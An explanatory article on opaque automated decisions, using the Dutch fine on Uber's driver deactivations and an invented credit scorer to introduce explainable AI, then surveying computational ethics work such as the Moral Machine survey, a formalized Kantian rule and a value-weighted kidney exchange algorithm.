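# Computational ethics and explainable AI as responses to opaque automated decisions

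## What makes an automated decision opaque, and to whom?

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software produces with little or no human judgement of the individual case. Lenders use software to refuse loans, platforms to suspend workers, and hospitals to rank patients. The affected person often cannot find out why the decision was made, and sometimes the organisation that runs the software cannot either. Researchers call this opacity. Two fields respond to it. Computational ethics tries to state moral judgement precisely enough for a machine to apply it and for people to test it. Explainable AI tries to make the decisions of complex software understandable. How much either field can help depends on what information is missing and who lacks it.

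### Uber's automatic deactivations

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of EUR 824,990,000 on Uber for automated decisions about its drivers. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems deactivated a driver's account temporarily on suspicion of fraud or when customer reviews fell too low, and permanently when the reviews stayed low. Sterling's Reuters article, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports that the systems flagged suspected fraud when a driver appeared to have taken an unnecessary detour to inflate the fare or accepted trips without intending to complete them. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said of the drivers, "From one moment to the next, they no longer had any income through Uber" (quoted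 in PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, 2026).

The case began when 171 French drivers complained to the French regulator, the CNIL, through a human rights association, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) dates the complaint to 2020, with additions in 2021. The Swiss association PersonalData.IO, which helped the drivers get their data, gives 2019 in its press release, *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026). The Dutch authority took the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, and examined incidents from 2018 to 2022. It found that Uber had breached the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, by making decisions with serious consequences without any human involvement and by not telling drivers enough about them.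 The authority reports that Uber has since ended both breaches.

Uber disputes much of this. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it had never automated a permanent deactivation, and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026) quotes a company statement that the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago". Uber has appealed and no court has given a final ruling, so it is still unsettled whether a human looked at the permanent deactivations.

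The ratings system, as the authority describes it, involves little difficult technology. Any driver who was told the threshold could understand a rule that deactivates an account when its rating stays below it. The fraud checks may have been more complex, and the regulators' public summaries do not describe how Uber's systems identified suspected fraud. But based on the authority's findings, a driver's first obstacle was that Uber had not explained enough, which advances in computer science cannot fix.

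### From a recorded fact to a refusal

Automated decisions of this kind share a structure. Someone chooses which facts about a person to record, and the recorded facts used in the calculation are called features. A model, a function that developers usually fit to data about past cases, turns the features into a score or an answer. Someone also sets a threshold, and the organisation decides what happens on each side of it. For an Uber driver with poor reviews, the features were the ratings, and the outcome was an active or deactivated account.

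An invented credit scorer, small enough to check by hand, makes the steps visible. It has three features, each of them a yes or a no. Every applicant starts with 20 points. A stable job adds 30, low debt adds 10, the two together add a further 30, and a long credit history adds 10. Write *J*, *D* and *H* for the job, the low debt and the history, each equal to 1 if the applicant has it and 0 if not:

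$$\text{score} = 20 + 30J + 10D + 30JD + 10H$$

The bank approves applicants who score 60 points or more. The scorer uses three yes-or-no features, so there are only eight kinds of applicant, and one table lists every possible output.

| Stable job | Low debt | Long credit history | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 20 | refuse |
| no | no | yes | 30 | refuse |
| no | yes | no | 30 | refuse |
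| no | yes | yes | 40 | refuse |
| yes | no | no | 50 | refuse |
| yes | no | yes | 60 | approve |
| yes | yes | no | 90 | approve |
| yes | yes | yes | 100 | approve |

Ana has a long credit history, no stable job and high debt. She scores 20 + 10 = 30, and the bank refuses her.

The table shows that no applicant without a stable job can score above 40, so debt and history make no difference to the outcome for those applicants. The threshold matters as much as the points. At 50, the bank would also approve applicants who have a stable job and nothing else. Ana would get her loan only if the bank lowered the threshold to 30, and it would then approve seven of the eight kinds of applicant. Somebody also had to decide what counts as "stable", and the formula doesn't show that decision.

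The scorer is about as simple as a scorer can be, but it is a black box to Ana, who sees only a letter refusing her the loan. She could get the same letter from a bank that turned down everyone in her postcode, or from one whose clerk had typed her details into the wrong file. So she cannot tell whether to correct a record, pay off a debt, look for a different job or complain of discrimination.

### Secrecy, missing expertise and complexity

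Opacity is a relation between a process and a person. The philosopher Paul Humphreys defined it that way in 2009, and *Deep opacity and AI* (Müller, 2025) starts from his definition. On his definition, a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know every element of the process that is relevant to knowing its result. So Ana's scorer is opaque to Ana but transparent to the programmer who wrote it. It would stop being opaque to Ana once the bank sent her the table and she understood it.

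*The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) sets out the three sources of opacity that Jenna Burrell identified in an often-cited 2016 paper: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, a lack of technical knowledge among observers, and a mismatch between how machine learning works and how people reason.

The decision is opaque to Ana because the bank keeps its table secret. Organisations usually defend such secrecy by saying that the model is a trade secret or that people who knew how it worked would game it. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, define gaming narrowly, as socially undesirable strategic behaviour that wins people outcomes they do not merit. By this definition, an applicant who persuades a friend's company to issue a sham employment contract is gaming the scorer, but one who learns how much a stable job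 counts and then finds one is not. They also point out that an organisation with a bad model has every reason to offer the same two defences, and conclude that regulators should not take either at face value. This argument about incentives does not establish how often secrecy hides a bad model. Their opening example is a program that Amazon developed to screen CVs, which systematically disadvantaged women. Amazon found the fault by testing the program, but an applicant with a single rejection could not have found it, because the bias lay in a pattern across many applications.

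If the bank published its formula, some applicants would still not be able to work out what it meant for them, because reading formulas and code is a specialist skill. Burrell called this technical illiteracy. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), a paper mostly about soldiers, argues more broadly that a system can be understandable in principle but opaque in practice to users who lack the capacities to question it, and that illiteracy is only one of the limits that can stop them. A loan officer with two minutes for each file may understand formulas and still be no better off than Ana.

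Complexity can make a model opaque to experts too. Burrell, quoted in *Data over dialogue* (2025), attributes the problem to a mismatch between "mathematical optimization" over very many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning". The three yes-or-no features in Ana's scorer give 2³ = 8 kinds of applicant. Forty such features would give 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, too many for anyone to read in a table. If each of the forty simply added its own points, a list of forty numbers would still describe the whole model. The difficulty comes from terms like the 30-point bonus for having both a stable job and low debt, where the worth of one feature depends on another. A model that can combine forty features freely can have as many separate terms as there are kinds of applicant. Neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple units and adjust the connections between them during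 training, learn such combinations without anyone having written them down. An opaque model, or black box, is one whose path from input to output people cannot follow because it is secret, too complex, or both.

Burrell separated the sources of opacity because they call for different remedies, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). The legal scholar Chesterman, in *AI's "Black Box" Problem*, makes much the same distinctions and proposes a remedy for each. A court can order a company to open a proprietary system. If understanding a system only takes specialist skill, judges can call experts, as they do in other fields. For models that even experts cannot follow, Chesterman sees three options: developing new forms of explanation, accepting that some machine decisions have none, or keeping machines out of some decisions altogether. *The What, the Why, and the How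 of Artificial Explanations* likewise holds that software that generates explanations can help with missing expertise and with complexity, while secrecy can be hard to solve and in some cases perhaps ought to stay. If that is right, explainable AI would have done little by itself for the French drivers, because Uber could have kept the explanations secret.

In practice these sources of opacity overlap, and a company may find it convenient to blame technical complexity for what it has chosen to keep secret. Cofone and Strandburg think technical opacity gets too much attention. Even where nobody can trace how a model reaches its outputs, its owner can disclose what data it was trained on, the main design choices, and how often it errs and for which groups.

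### Who needs to know what

Müller classifies opacity by who doesn't know the reasons for a decision. Opacity is "shallow" when only the affected person lacks the reasons and the institution could find them if it wanted to. It is "standard" when the analysts don't know them either, and "deep" when the analysts couldn't know them even after their best efforts. This distinction is useful because the people involved in a decision want different things from an explanation.

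Ana needs to know that software made the decision, which facts about her it used, and what would have to change for her to get the loan. Knowing the facts lets her correct any that are wrong. She has no use for the scorer's average accuracy. The loan officer who passes on the refusal has to decide whether to follow the score in this case, and then answer for that decision. Müller thinks the real demand at present is that people who use an AI system be able to explain the decisions they based on it. The officer may most need to know what the scorer leaves out, such as the fact that Ana starts a permanent job next month.

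A developer needs to know whether the model works for the right reasons and where it will fail, which means examining many cases and, above all, the training data. An auditor, someone outside the team who checks whether the system works lawfully, accurately and fairly, also needs many cases but cannot assume that the company is being candid about them. An auditor of the Amazon program would have had to compare its outputs for men and women across many applications, because even an excellent explanation of one rejection might not have revealed the bias.

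### The vocabulary of explanation

A local explanation accounts for a single output. For example, Ana scored 30, with 20 points that everyone gets and 10 for her credit history, but she needed 60. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all the cases it might be given, as the eight-row table does. Ana mostly wants a local explanation, while an auditor mostly wants a global one but will want both when investigating a complaint.

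There are also two ways to explain a model's output. One is to use an interpretable model, which is simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches each output. Ana's scorer is interpretable to anybody who has the formula. The other is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. The bank would need this if it replaced the scorer with a neural network. One common form, feature attribution, gives each feature a number for its share in one output. Another, the counterfactual explanation, states a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. Both are easy to calculate for Ana, although the joint bonus makes it harder than it looks to tell how many points belong to the job and how many to the debt.

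A post-hoc explanation is separate from the model, so it can be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation correctly describes what the model computes, and an explanation can match the model's decisions without being faithful. Suppose that someone who does not have the bank's formula summarises the scorer with a simpler one that drops the joint bonus. The summary starts at 12.5 and adds 45 for a stable job, 25 for low debt and 10 for a long history. With the threshold at 60, it gives the right outcome for all eight kinds of applicant, but its scores are all wrong by 7.5 points, and it does not show that a stable job and low debt count for more together than separately. If the bank raised the threshold to 65, the summary would also give some wrong outcomes. Applicants with a stable job, high debt and a long history would pass under the summary with 67.5 points,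 but the bank would refuse them because their actual score is 60.

### Two responses

Finally, even if the bank gives Ana the formula, the table and her own record, she may still ask why a lender should weigh a stable job so heavily that no credit history, however good, can make up for the lack of one. The formula provides only a causal account of the refusal, but Müller observes that people who ask "why?" after a refusal also want reasons that justify it.

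Researchers in computational ethics try to write the principle that would justify a decision of this sort as an algorithm, and to compare what the algorithm recommends with what people judge to be right. This makes the moral rule explicit and open to challenge before a machine applies it. Researchers in explainable AI take the model that the bank already runs and try to explain to Ana, the loan officer or an auditor what it computes. The Uber drivers had a use for both. They needed to know which detour or run of ratings had made them lose their accounts, and they could also argue that a low rating should not end anyone's income before a person has looked at it.

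## What is computational ethics?

Ana's bank would have to state a moral principle to defend the weight that its scorer gives to a stable job, and state it precisely enough for someone to compare it with the formula. *Computational ethics* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) proposed a research programme for producing such principles. The paper has twenty authors, including philosophers, psychologists, computer scientists, economists and lawyers. They think that work on the ethics of AI has paid too little attention to cognitive science, especially to how people actually make moral decisions.

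Awad, Levine and colleagues model computational ethics on David Marr's theory of vision. Marr treated seeing as an algorithm, a process that turns one kind of information (light falling on the eye) into another (a description of the objects in view). Stating this process mathematically let engineers program parts of it into machines and gave psychologists more exact hypotheses about human sight, and each group learned from the other. Awad, Levine and colleagues hope for the same with moral judgement, where the input is a description of a case and the output is a verdict such as "permissible".

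The analogy is weaker in one respect, because nobody can check whether a refusal was fair just by looking, as they could if a vision program labeled a chair as a dog.

Under one definition, computational ethics is work that expresses normative and descriptive ethics as algorithms. Normative ethics is the study of what is right, and descriptive ethics is the study of what people believe is right and how they arrive at those beliefs. The definition also includes work that uses the results for either of the programme's two goals, which are to build AI systems that behave ethically and to understand human moral judgement better. The rationing of hospital beds and ventilators in an epidemic illustrates the second goal. Clinicians often decide by implicit principles that they may not be aware of and that vary between clinicians. A model trained on their past decisions could reveal those principles,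 and ethicists and clinicians, with input from the public, could then decide which were sound and which were prejudice.

### Formalizing and evaluating

The programme has two stages. In one, called "formalize", researchers write moral ideas as algorithms. Some start from normative theories and express their principles as rules or in formal logic. Others start from psychology and model how people judge. One such model represents the reasoning behind the question "what if everyone did that?". It estimates how many people want to do something and are able to, works out the consequences if they all did it, and converts the result into a degree of moral acceptability. It would rate picking one flower in a park as more acceptable where few visitors want flowers than where thousands do. Other researchers work on conflicts between values. They can program principles into a system (top-down), train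 it on people's decisions (bottom-up), or combine the two.

In the "evaluate" stage, researchers examine what machines and people then do. They may ask whether a program matches human judgement or whether it performs as it should. A program that copies a human bias passes the first test but fails the second. Testing a rule on patient data can also reveal unfairness that isn't obvious from the rule itself. For example, a seemingly reasonable rule that gives donated kidneys to patients in better general health may disadvantage poorer people, who tend to have more other illnesses. The authors want such checks to continue after a system goes into use, partly because people adapt to machines. A judge who consults a risk score before deciding on bail may be tempted to rely on it so that the machine is blamed for a controversial decision.

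### Reflective equilibrium and its computational version

Reflective equilibrium links the stages. *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2009) traces this method to a 1951 paper by the philosopher John Rawls. People who use it adjust general principles and judgements about particular cases until the two agree. For example, someone might believe that a lender may use any fact that predicts repayment, but also feel that refusing everyone in one postcode is wrong, even if postcodes predict repayment. They have to change one of these views. They might narrow the principle to facts about the applicant's own conduct, or decide on reflection that the intuition was mistaken. If they narrow the principle, new cases will test it, such as whether losing a stable job counts as conduct when the factory closed.

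In computational reflective equilibrium, as Awad, Levine and colleagues describe it, principles must take the form of logic, formulas, code or models. Researchers measure intuitions statistically, in representative samples of experts and the public, instead of relying on one philosopher's intuitions. They then compare the principles with the intuitions on test cases, which may be toy examples, extreme cases, real cases or simulations, using a chosen measure such as accuracy or bias. Where a principle and an intuition conflict, people revise or abandon one of them and test again.

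The purpose is consistency, meaning that cases alike in every relevant respect should get similar decisions. This is hard to achieve in a mind or a large AI system because fixing one part can create an inconsistency elsewhere, there are too many possible inputs to check, and the system keeps learning.

### Should a self-driving car spare the young?

One conflict concerns self-driving cars. In 2016 the German transport minister appointed a commission of fourteen members, drawn from fields such as philosophy, law and the car industry, and led by a former constitutional judge. Rule 9 of the Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) strictly prohibits any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. Christoph Lütge, a member of the commission, explained why in the Technical University of Munich interview *World's first ethical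 guidelines for automated driving*. Asked about a car that must hit either a child or an older person, he said the car should not decide by personal characteristics because human dignity is inviolable.

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) measured public opinion through a website, the Moral Machine, which opened in June 2016. The site showed visitors a self-driving car that would kill one of two groups, depending on whether it stayed on course or swerved, and asked which outcome they preferred. Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the other twelve covered six contrasts, with two dilemmas for each: men and women, young and old, fit and less fit, high and low social status, humans and pets, and more and fewer characters. In each dilemma the software also randomly varied which group would survive if the car stayed on course, whether one group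 was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The researchers could estimate the effect of each of these nine factors averaged over the others.

The Moral Machine experiment collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries, dependencies and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing younger characters was 0.49 higher than for older ones. With two possible outcomes, that means about three in four choices favoured the young.

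Awad, Levine and colleagues do not settle the conflict between the commission and the public. An invented pass through their procedure shows what settling it would involve. Start with a formal principle that fits rule 9. Write $n_{\text{stay}}$ for the number of people the car would hit if it stayed on course, and $n_{\text{swerve}}$ for the number if it swerved:

$$\text{swerve if and only if } n_{\text{swerve}} < n_{\text{stay}}$$

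Age does not appear in the formula, so it cannot affect the outcome. The commission also says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". The survey measured an intuitive preference for the young, and three test cases are enough to show that this preference conflicts with the formula.

| Ahead of the car | In the other lane | Result of the formula | Preference in the survey |
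|---|---|---|---|
| one child | one elderly man | stays, hits the child | spare the child |
| one elderly man | one child | stays, hits the man | spare the child |
| two elderly men | one child | swerves, hits the child | unclear from the averages |

The formula's result matches the public's preference when the elderly man is ahead of the car, but not when the child is. When there are two elderly men, the public's preference for saving more lives conflicts with its preference for saving the young, so researchers would have to look at people's answers to that particular combination.

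One option is to revise the principle so that the car spares a child whenever the numbers are equal. This removes the disagreement but breaks rule 9. Programmers would also need an age at which childhood ends, and a policy for when the car's cameras are only 70 per cent sure that a figure is a child. The survey doesn't address that uncertainty, because its dilemmas presented every character's age and fate as certain. The other option is to revise the intuition. Researchers could put Lütge's argument to a representative sample, ask the question again and see whether the preference shrinks. If it did not, they would know exactly where the commission and the public disagree, but would have no rule for deciding which view should change. The paper leaves that to "collective reflection and cooperative scientific work", and says that the practical steps for reaching equilibrium remain to be determined.

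### Machine ethics and the name

The name "computational ethics" is older than this programme. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, gives "robot ethics", "machine ethics" and "computational ethics" as three names for the study of machines that might make good ethical decisions.

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor describes four kinds of ethical machine. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose operation has ethical consequences, intended or not. Ana's scorer is one, and so is a watch that helps its owner arrive at appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has precautions built into its design, like a cash machine that checks the balance and limits daily withdrawals. An explicit ethical agent applies general principles to varied situations and can work out a reasonable answer when those principles conflict. A full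 ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do. Moor thought researchers should aim for explicit ethical agents, because full ones might never exist and implicit ones were too modest a goal. Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses the classification's value for regulators in light of the EU's AI Act.

Under Moor's scheme, a bank that kept postcodes out of its scorer for fairness would have an implicit ethical agent. An explicit agent would require software that could weigh fairness against the risk of default in Ana's case.

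The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson, who later co-authored the 2022 paper, tried to build explicit ethical agents. They started from W. D. Ross's view that people have several duties, any of which a stronger duty can override. Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty is stronger, but a machine needs a more definite method. Anderson and Anderson took cases in which a patient refuses treatment and on which they believed ethicists agreed, and used a program to generalize a principle from them. The resulting principle was that the doctor should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if it would lead to any harm or to a severe loss of benefit. This principle is short enough for a patient to read and dispute. Anderson and Anderson believe that nobody had stated it before, although it was implicit in the ethicists' judgements.

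Segun (2020), in *From machine ethics to computational ethics*, objects to treating the two names as synonyms. In Segun's account, machine ethicists ask which ethical theory a machine should follow and whether a machine could be a moral agent, while computational ethicists write and test the algorithms. Segun concedes that the fields overlap, so the difference is one of emphasis. Awad, Levine and colleagues use the name more broadly to include the study of human morality, so a psychologist who models how children learn moral rules could be doing computational ethics.

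### What the programme offers against opacity

Awad, Levine and colleagues treat explainable AI as a separate, neighbouring field. Their own programme bears on opacity through explicit principles and through experiments.

Suppose the bank had to commit to the principle that lacking one favourable feature should never be enough for a refusal. An auditor could dispute that principle and also check whether the scorer follows it. The scorer would fail the check, because an applicant with low debt and a long credit history but no stable job scores 40 points and is refused. Explaining Ana's score would not have revealed this failure unless someone had first said what the scorer should do.

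This benefit depends on the principle staying readable, which the programme does not guarantee. Its definition of "algorithm" is broad enough to include models that learn from data, so a neural network trained on millions of moral judgements would qualify. Such a network could be as hard to follow as the model whose decisions it was supposed to improve. The programme's own proponents warn that black-box methods of instilling ethics undermine trust.

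One proposal for systems that are already opaque is to run controlled experiments like those psychologists use on people. Nobody can read a person's reasons from the brain, and people's own explanations are only sometimes accurate. So researchers change one thing and watch what happens, for instance by sending employers CVs identical except for the applicant's gender. Some have begun to test hiring algorithms in the same way. These tests do not require access to the code, so they can work on secret models as well as complex ones.

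Experimentation has limits even on Ana's scorer. An experimenter who could submit invented applications would find that giving Ana a stable job turns her refusal into an approval, while lowering only her debt does not. The experimenter might wrongly conclude that the bank ignores debt, but low debt decides the outcome for an applicant with a stable job and a short credit history. An experiment shows what a change does only in the cases tried, and a model with forty features has far too many cases to try them all.

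Moor suggested another test, asking the machine to justify its decisions. He preferred this to comparing its decisions with human ones, because humans disagree so much about ethics. But a machine might give a persuasive justification that had no part in producing the decision, so a good argument is not evidence of how the machine reached it.

### The call for a moratorium

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, argue that commercial development of machines that reason morally without live human input should stop until someone offers better reasons for building them. They examine six reasons that machine ethicists give and find all six inadequate.

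One reason given for building machines that reason morally is that they are inevitable. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a machine can work in a morally charged situation without taking on a moral role. Their example is Corti, software that listens to emergency calls and alerts the operator to signs of a heart attack. Lives depend on the software, but the operator still decides how to respond. Another reason given is that moral reasoning would prevent machines from harming people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that engineers already prevent harm with guards on lawnmowers and sensors in lift doors, and that calling a safe machine "moral" encourages people to believe it cares about them.

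*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects replies from eight researchers, who often disagree with one another. The Andersons say they never wanted machines to take over every moral role, and would keep humans in the loop where the ethics is in dispute. They do think autonomous machines will inevitably do things that matter ethically. Ben Byford argues that in some settings, such as driving, people can't react fast enough to make the decision themselves. Alan Winfield defends the research as science but doubts that it is wise to use such machines in the real world, a position that a supporter of the moratorium could largely accept. Awad, Levine and colleagues add that a shortage of carers will bring more robots into nursing homes, where the robots will face moral trade-offs. They concede that inevitability does not make something good,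 and that relying on moral AI could weaken people's own moral reasoning.

The distinction between a moral situation and a moral role is useful for thinking about automated decisions, but a moratorium on selling machines as moral reasoners would do little about them. A bank that lets its scorer refuse applicants without review has given the scorer a moral role, but the moratorium would not affect the scorer because nobody claims that it can reason morally. Nor would the moratorium have affected Uber's rule on low ratings. Corti suggests leaving the decision with a person, which is a more relevant remedy.

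### From what people think to what is right

A survey can show that most people would spare the child, but not that they are right to. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues write that policymakers need not follow public opinion, but those who don't should be ready to explain why and to face a backlash when a car kills a child. They also found that respondents in countries with greater economic inequality had a stronger preference for sparing characters of high social status. Cars programmed to follow local opinion would therefore protect the poor least in the most unequal countries.

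Awad, Levine and colleagues give public opinion a more limited role. It might break a tie between normative theories or indicate that people will reject a policy. They also suggest programming machines with what the public would believe if free of ignorance, inattention and bias. For kidney allocation, researchers can ask people which features of a patient are morally relevant, measure how much weight people give each, and then correct the weights for bias. This is better than copying raw opinion, but someone has to decide which preferences count as bias, and that is itself a moral judgement. For example, the commission and most of the survey's respondents would disagree about whether favouring the young is a bias or an insight.

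Principles and intuitions can also agree and still be wrong. Anderson and Anderson point out that people did not always generally accept that slavery is wrong. A careful researcher in a slave-owning society might have found that its principles and intuitions agreed perfectly.

### Whose intuitions count?

The Andersons rely on ethicists and would keep machines out of any activity where ethicists disagree. Awad, Levine and colleagues want representative samples of both experts and the public. The Moral Machine's respondents were volunteers, probably similar to the internet-connected, tech-savvy people interested in driverless cars, and Awad, Dsouza and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the data as definitive. A worldwide average also hides differences between the three clusters the researchers found among the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. The preference for sparing the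 young was much weaker in an Eastern cluster that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and much stronger in a Southern one made up largely of Latin American countries and places with French influence.

The researchers who frame the questions are not representative either. Awad, Levine and colleagues acknowledge that most people in their field come from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, and that the early choice of whom to consult could shape everything built afterwards. For disagreements that ethical theory cannot resolve, they point to voting methods and citizens' deliberation, but consider these largely beyond the scope of their paper. Even a representative sample might poorly serve the people a decision affects. For example, a poll on when drivers should lose their accounts over low ratings would include many passengers and very few drivers.

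### Judgements that resist formalization

Another concern is that researchers might neglect moral concepts that are hard to express as algorithms. The German commission went further, stating in Rule 8 of its report that a genuine dilemma, such as a choice between one life and another, depends too much on the specific situation to be standardized or programmed in an ethically unquestionable way. A court can consider the special circumstances when it judges a driver after the event, but a programmer has to decide beforehand.

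Moor answers such objections by arguing that people act ethically without an algorithm that covers every situation, so a robot could have a procedure equivalent to whatever they use. That might be enough for a robot that only has to act well, but it would not help Ana, because neither she nor an auditor can inspect a procedure that nobody can state.

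## What happened when moral judgement was turned into working programs?

Whether Ana or an auditor could inspect a moral procedure depends largely on where its content came from. Researchers have written moral rules as formulas, derived rules from cases that ethicists had judged, estimated weights from surveys, and trained neural networks on more than a million verdicts. These programs differ greatly in the reasons they can show for a decision.

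### Kant's rule as a formula

Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, began with the version of Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative that tells people to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. Borrowing money on a false promise to repay it fails this test, because if everyone short of money did it, lenders would stop lending and the promise would no longer get anybody a loan.

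Kant called such a principle a maxim. Singh represents it as three parts: the circumstances, the act and the goal. For the borrower these are being short of money, promising falsely to repay a loan, and getting easy money. A person wills the maxim if they perform the act whenever the circumstances hold. The maxim is effective if the goal comes about exactly when the person wills it. For a maxim *M*, the rule is roughly:

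$$\big[\text{everyone wills } M \rightarrow M \text{ is not effective}\big] \rightarrow M \text{ is prohibited}$$

Ordinary logic has no symbol for "prohibited", so Singh used a deontic logic, which adds an operator for obligation. She added the rule as an axiom to an existing version of that logic in Isabelle, a theorem prover that checks proofs step by step. The user supplies a maxim and a few background facts, and Isabelle searches for a proof that the act is prohibited, permissible or obligatory. It can also list the facts the proof used.

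To show that lying is wrong, Singh supplied two main facts: a liar's goal requires somebody to believe the falsehood, and if everyone utters a particular falsehood, nobody believes it. Isabelle proved from these that lying defeats its own goal when everyone does it, so it is prohibited. A joke may also be false, but it can amuse people who don't believe it, and Isabelle proved that joking is permissible. An auditor could object to one identifiable line of the proof on the grounds that people often do believe falsehoods that everyone repeats.

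A second example shows why a written proof is useful. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argued that you may lie to a murderer who comes to your door looking for a victim, because the murderer is deceiving you too. Singh wrote Korsgaard's assumptions about belief and trust into the program, and Isabelle proved that the lie is permissible. But according to a comment in the code, the proof did not use those assumptions, which were too weak to produce a prohibition. A reader can therefore see that the program reached Korsgaard's verdict without using her reasoning.

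Singh wrote eight tests of whether a formalization behaves as Kantian ethics should. For instance, obligations should never contradict each other, and the logic should be able to prohibit both natural acts such as killing and conventional ones such as promising. Her version passed all eight, Moshe Kroy's 1976 formalization passed two, and the logic without any Kantian axiom passed none. Singh developed her version against these tests, so its perfect score shows that it does what she intended but not how it would handle new cases.

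A harder problem is turning a real situation into a maxim. Singh gives the example of a liar named John Doe who includes his name in the circumstances, so that the maxim covers only people with that name. The rule should prohibit this maxim but doesn't. The user of Singh's program has to decide that the name is irrelevant.

### Principles induced from cases

The Andersons' earlier program had generalized a principle from cases in which patients refused treatment. In 2014 they published GenEth, which applies the same idea to other kinds of dilemma. An ethicist uses whole numbers to rate how far each of two possible actions satisfies or violates certain duties, and says which action is right. GenEth then uses inductive logic programming, a method of finding general rules that fit a set of examples. It starts with a principle that covers every case and adds conditions until the principle covers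 the cases the ethicist approved and none of the others.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a care robot must either accept a patient's refusal to take medicine or notify a doctor. In one case, notifying scores 3 points better on preventing harm and 2 points worse on respecting the patient's choice, and an ethicist says to notify. In another, notifying scores only 1 point better on harm and the same 2 points worse on choice, and the ethicist says to accept the refusal. The principle "notify if this is at least 2 points better at preventing harm" fits both cases. If the ethicist later rejects notification in a case with a 2-point difference, the program has to raise the minimum to 3.

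The robot could justify its action by citing both the principle and the cases behind it. A patient could dispute either, or ask who decided that missing a dose was worth 3 points. Such numbers are also moral judgements, but the program does not evaluate them.

### Who gets the kidney?

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, based the moral judgements in their algorithm on the public's views. Many patients who need a kidney have a friend or relative who is willing to donate but incompatible. In a kidney exchange, two such patient-donor pairs trade, and each donor gives a kidney to the other pair's patient.

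A computer represents each pair as a point and draws an arrow from one pair to another if the first pair's donor suits the second pair's patient. A closed loop of arrows is a possible trade. Exchanges usually limit loops to two, three or four pairs, because surgeons must carry out all the operations at once so that no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney. Donors who come without a patient can also start a chain. Nobody can give two kidneys, so each pair can take part in at most one trade. Write $x_c = 1$ if the program chooses trade *c* and 0 if not, and $|c|$ for the number of patients who would receive a kidney in it. The standard problem is:

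$$\max \sum_c |c|\,x_c \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{c \text{ containing } v} x_c \le 1 \ \text{ for every pair } v$$

Often several solutions save the same number of people. Suppose one pair has a patient with blood type A and a donor with type B, and two other pairs each have a patient with type B and a donor with type A. The first pair can trade with either of the others, so one type B patient will not get a transplant. The standard program chooses between them arbitrarily, based on how the software happens to search.

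Freedman and colleagues wanted to settle such ties by public judgement. They first asked 100 people online which patient attributes an allocation policy morally ought and ought not to consider. The most popular were age, health-related behaviour and general health, though the question had mentioned age as an example. The researchers turned these into three either-or features, which give eight patient profiles and 28 pairs. Another 289 people then chose, for all 28 pairs, which patient should get the only kidney.

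To turn these 8,092 choices into weights, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, a method for ranking players from the results of their matches. Each profile *i* gets a score $p_i$, and the probability that a person prefers *i* to *j* is

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | no major problems | 1.000 |
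| 30 | 1 drink a month | skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | no major problems | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | no major problems | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | no major problems | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

For the top two profiles the formula gives 1 / 1.236, which predicts that about 81 per cent of people will prefer the patient without cancer. A large gap in scores means only that most people agree on the order, not that they think saving that patient is four times as important.

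The revised program first finds the largest number of patients that any set of trades can save. It then picks the set with the highest total score from those that save that many. So it never gives up two low-scoring patients to save one high-scoring patient. Freedman and colleagues ruled that out because they had not asked anyone to compare different numbers of people.

The researchers ran 20 simulations of five years of daily matching with each program. Both matched about 61.7 per cent of pairs overall. The standard program treated all profiles about equally, while the revised one matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Almost all of the difference fell on pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. The results depended on how the profiles were ranked, and barely changed when the researchers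 replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order.

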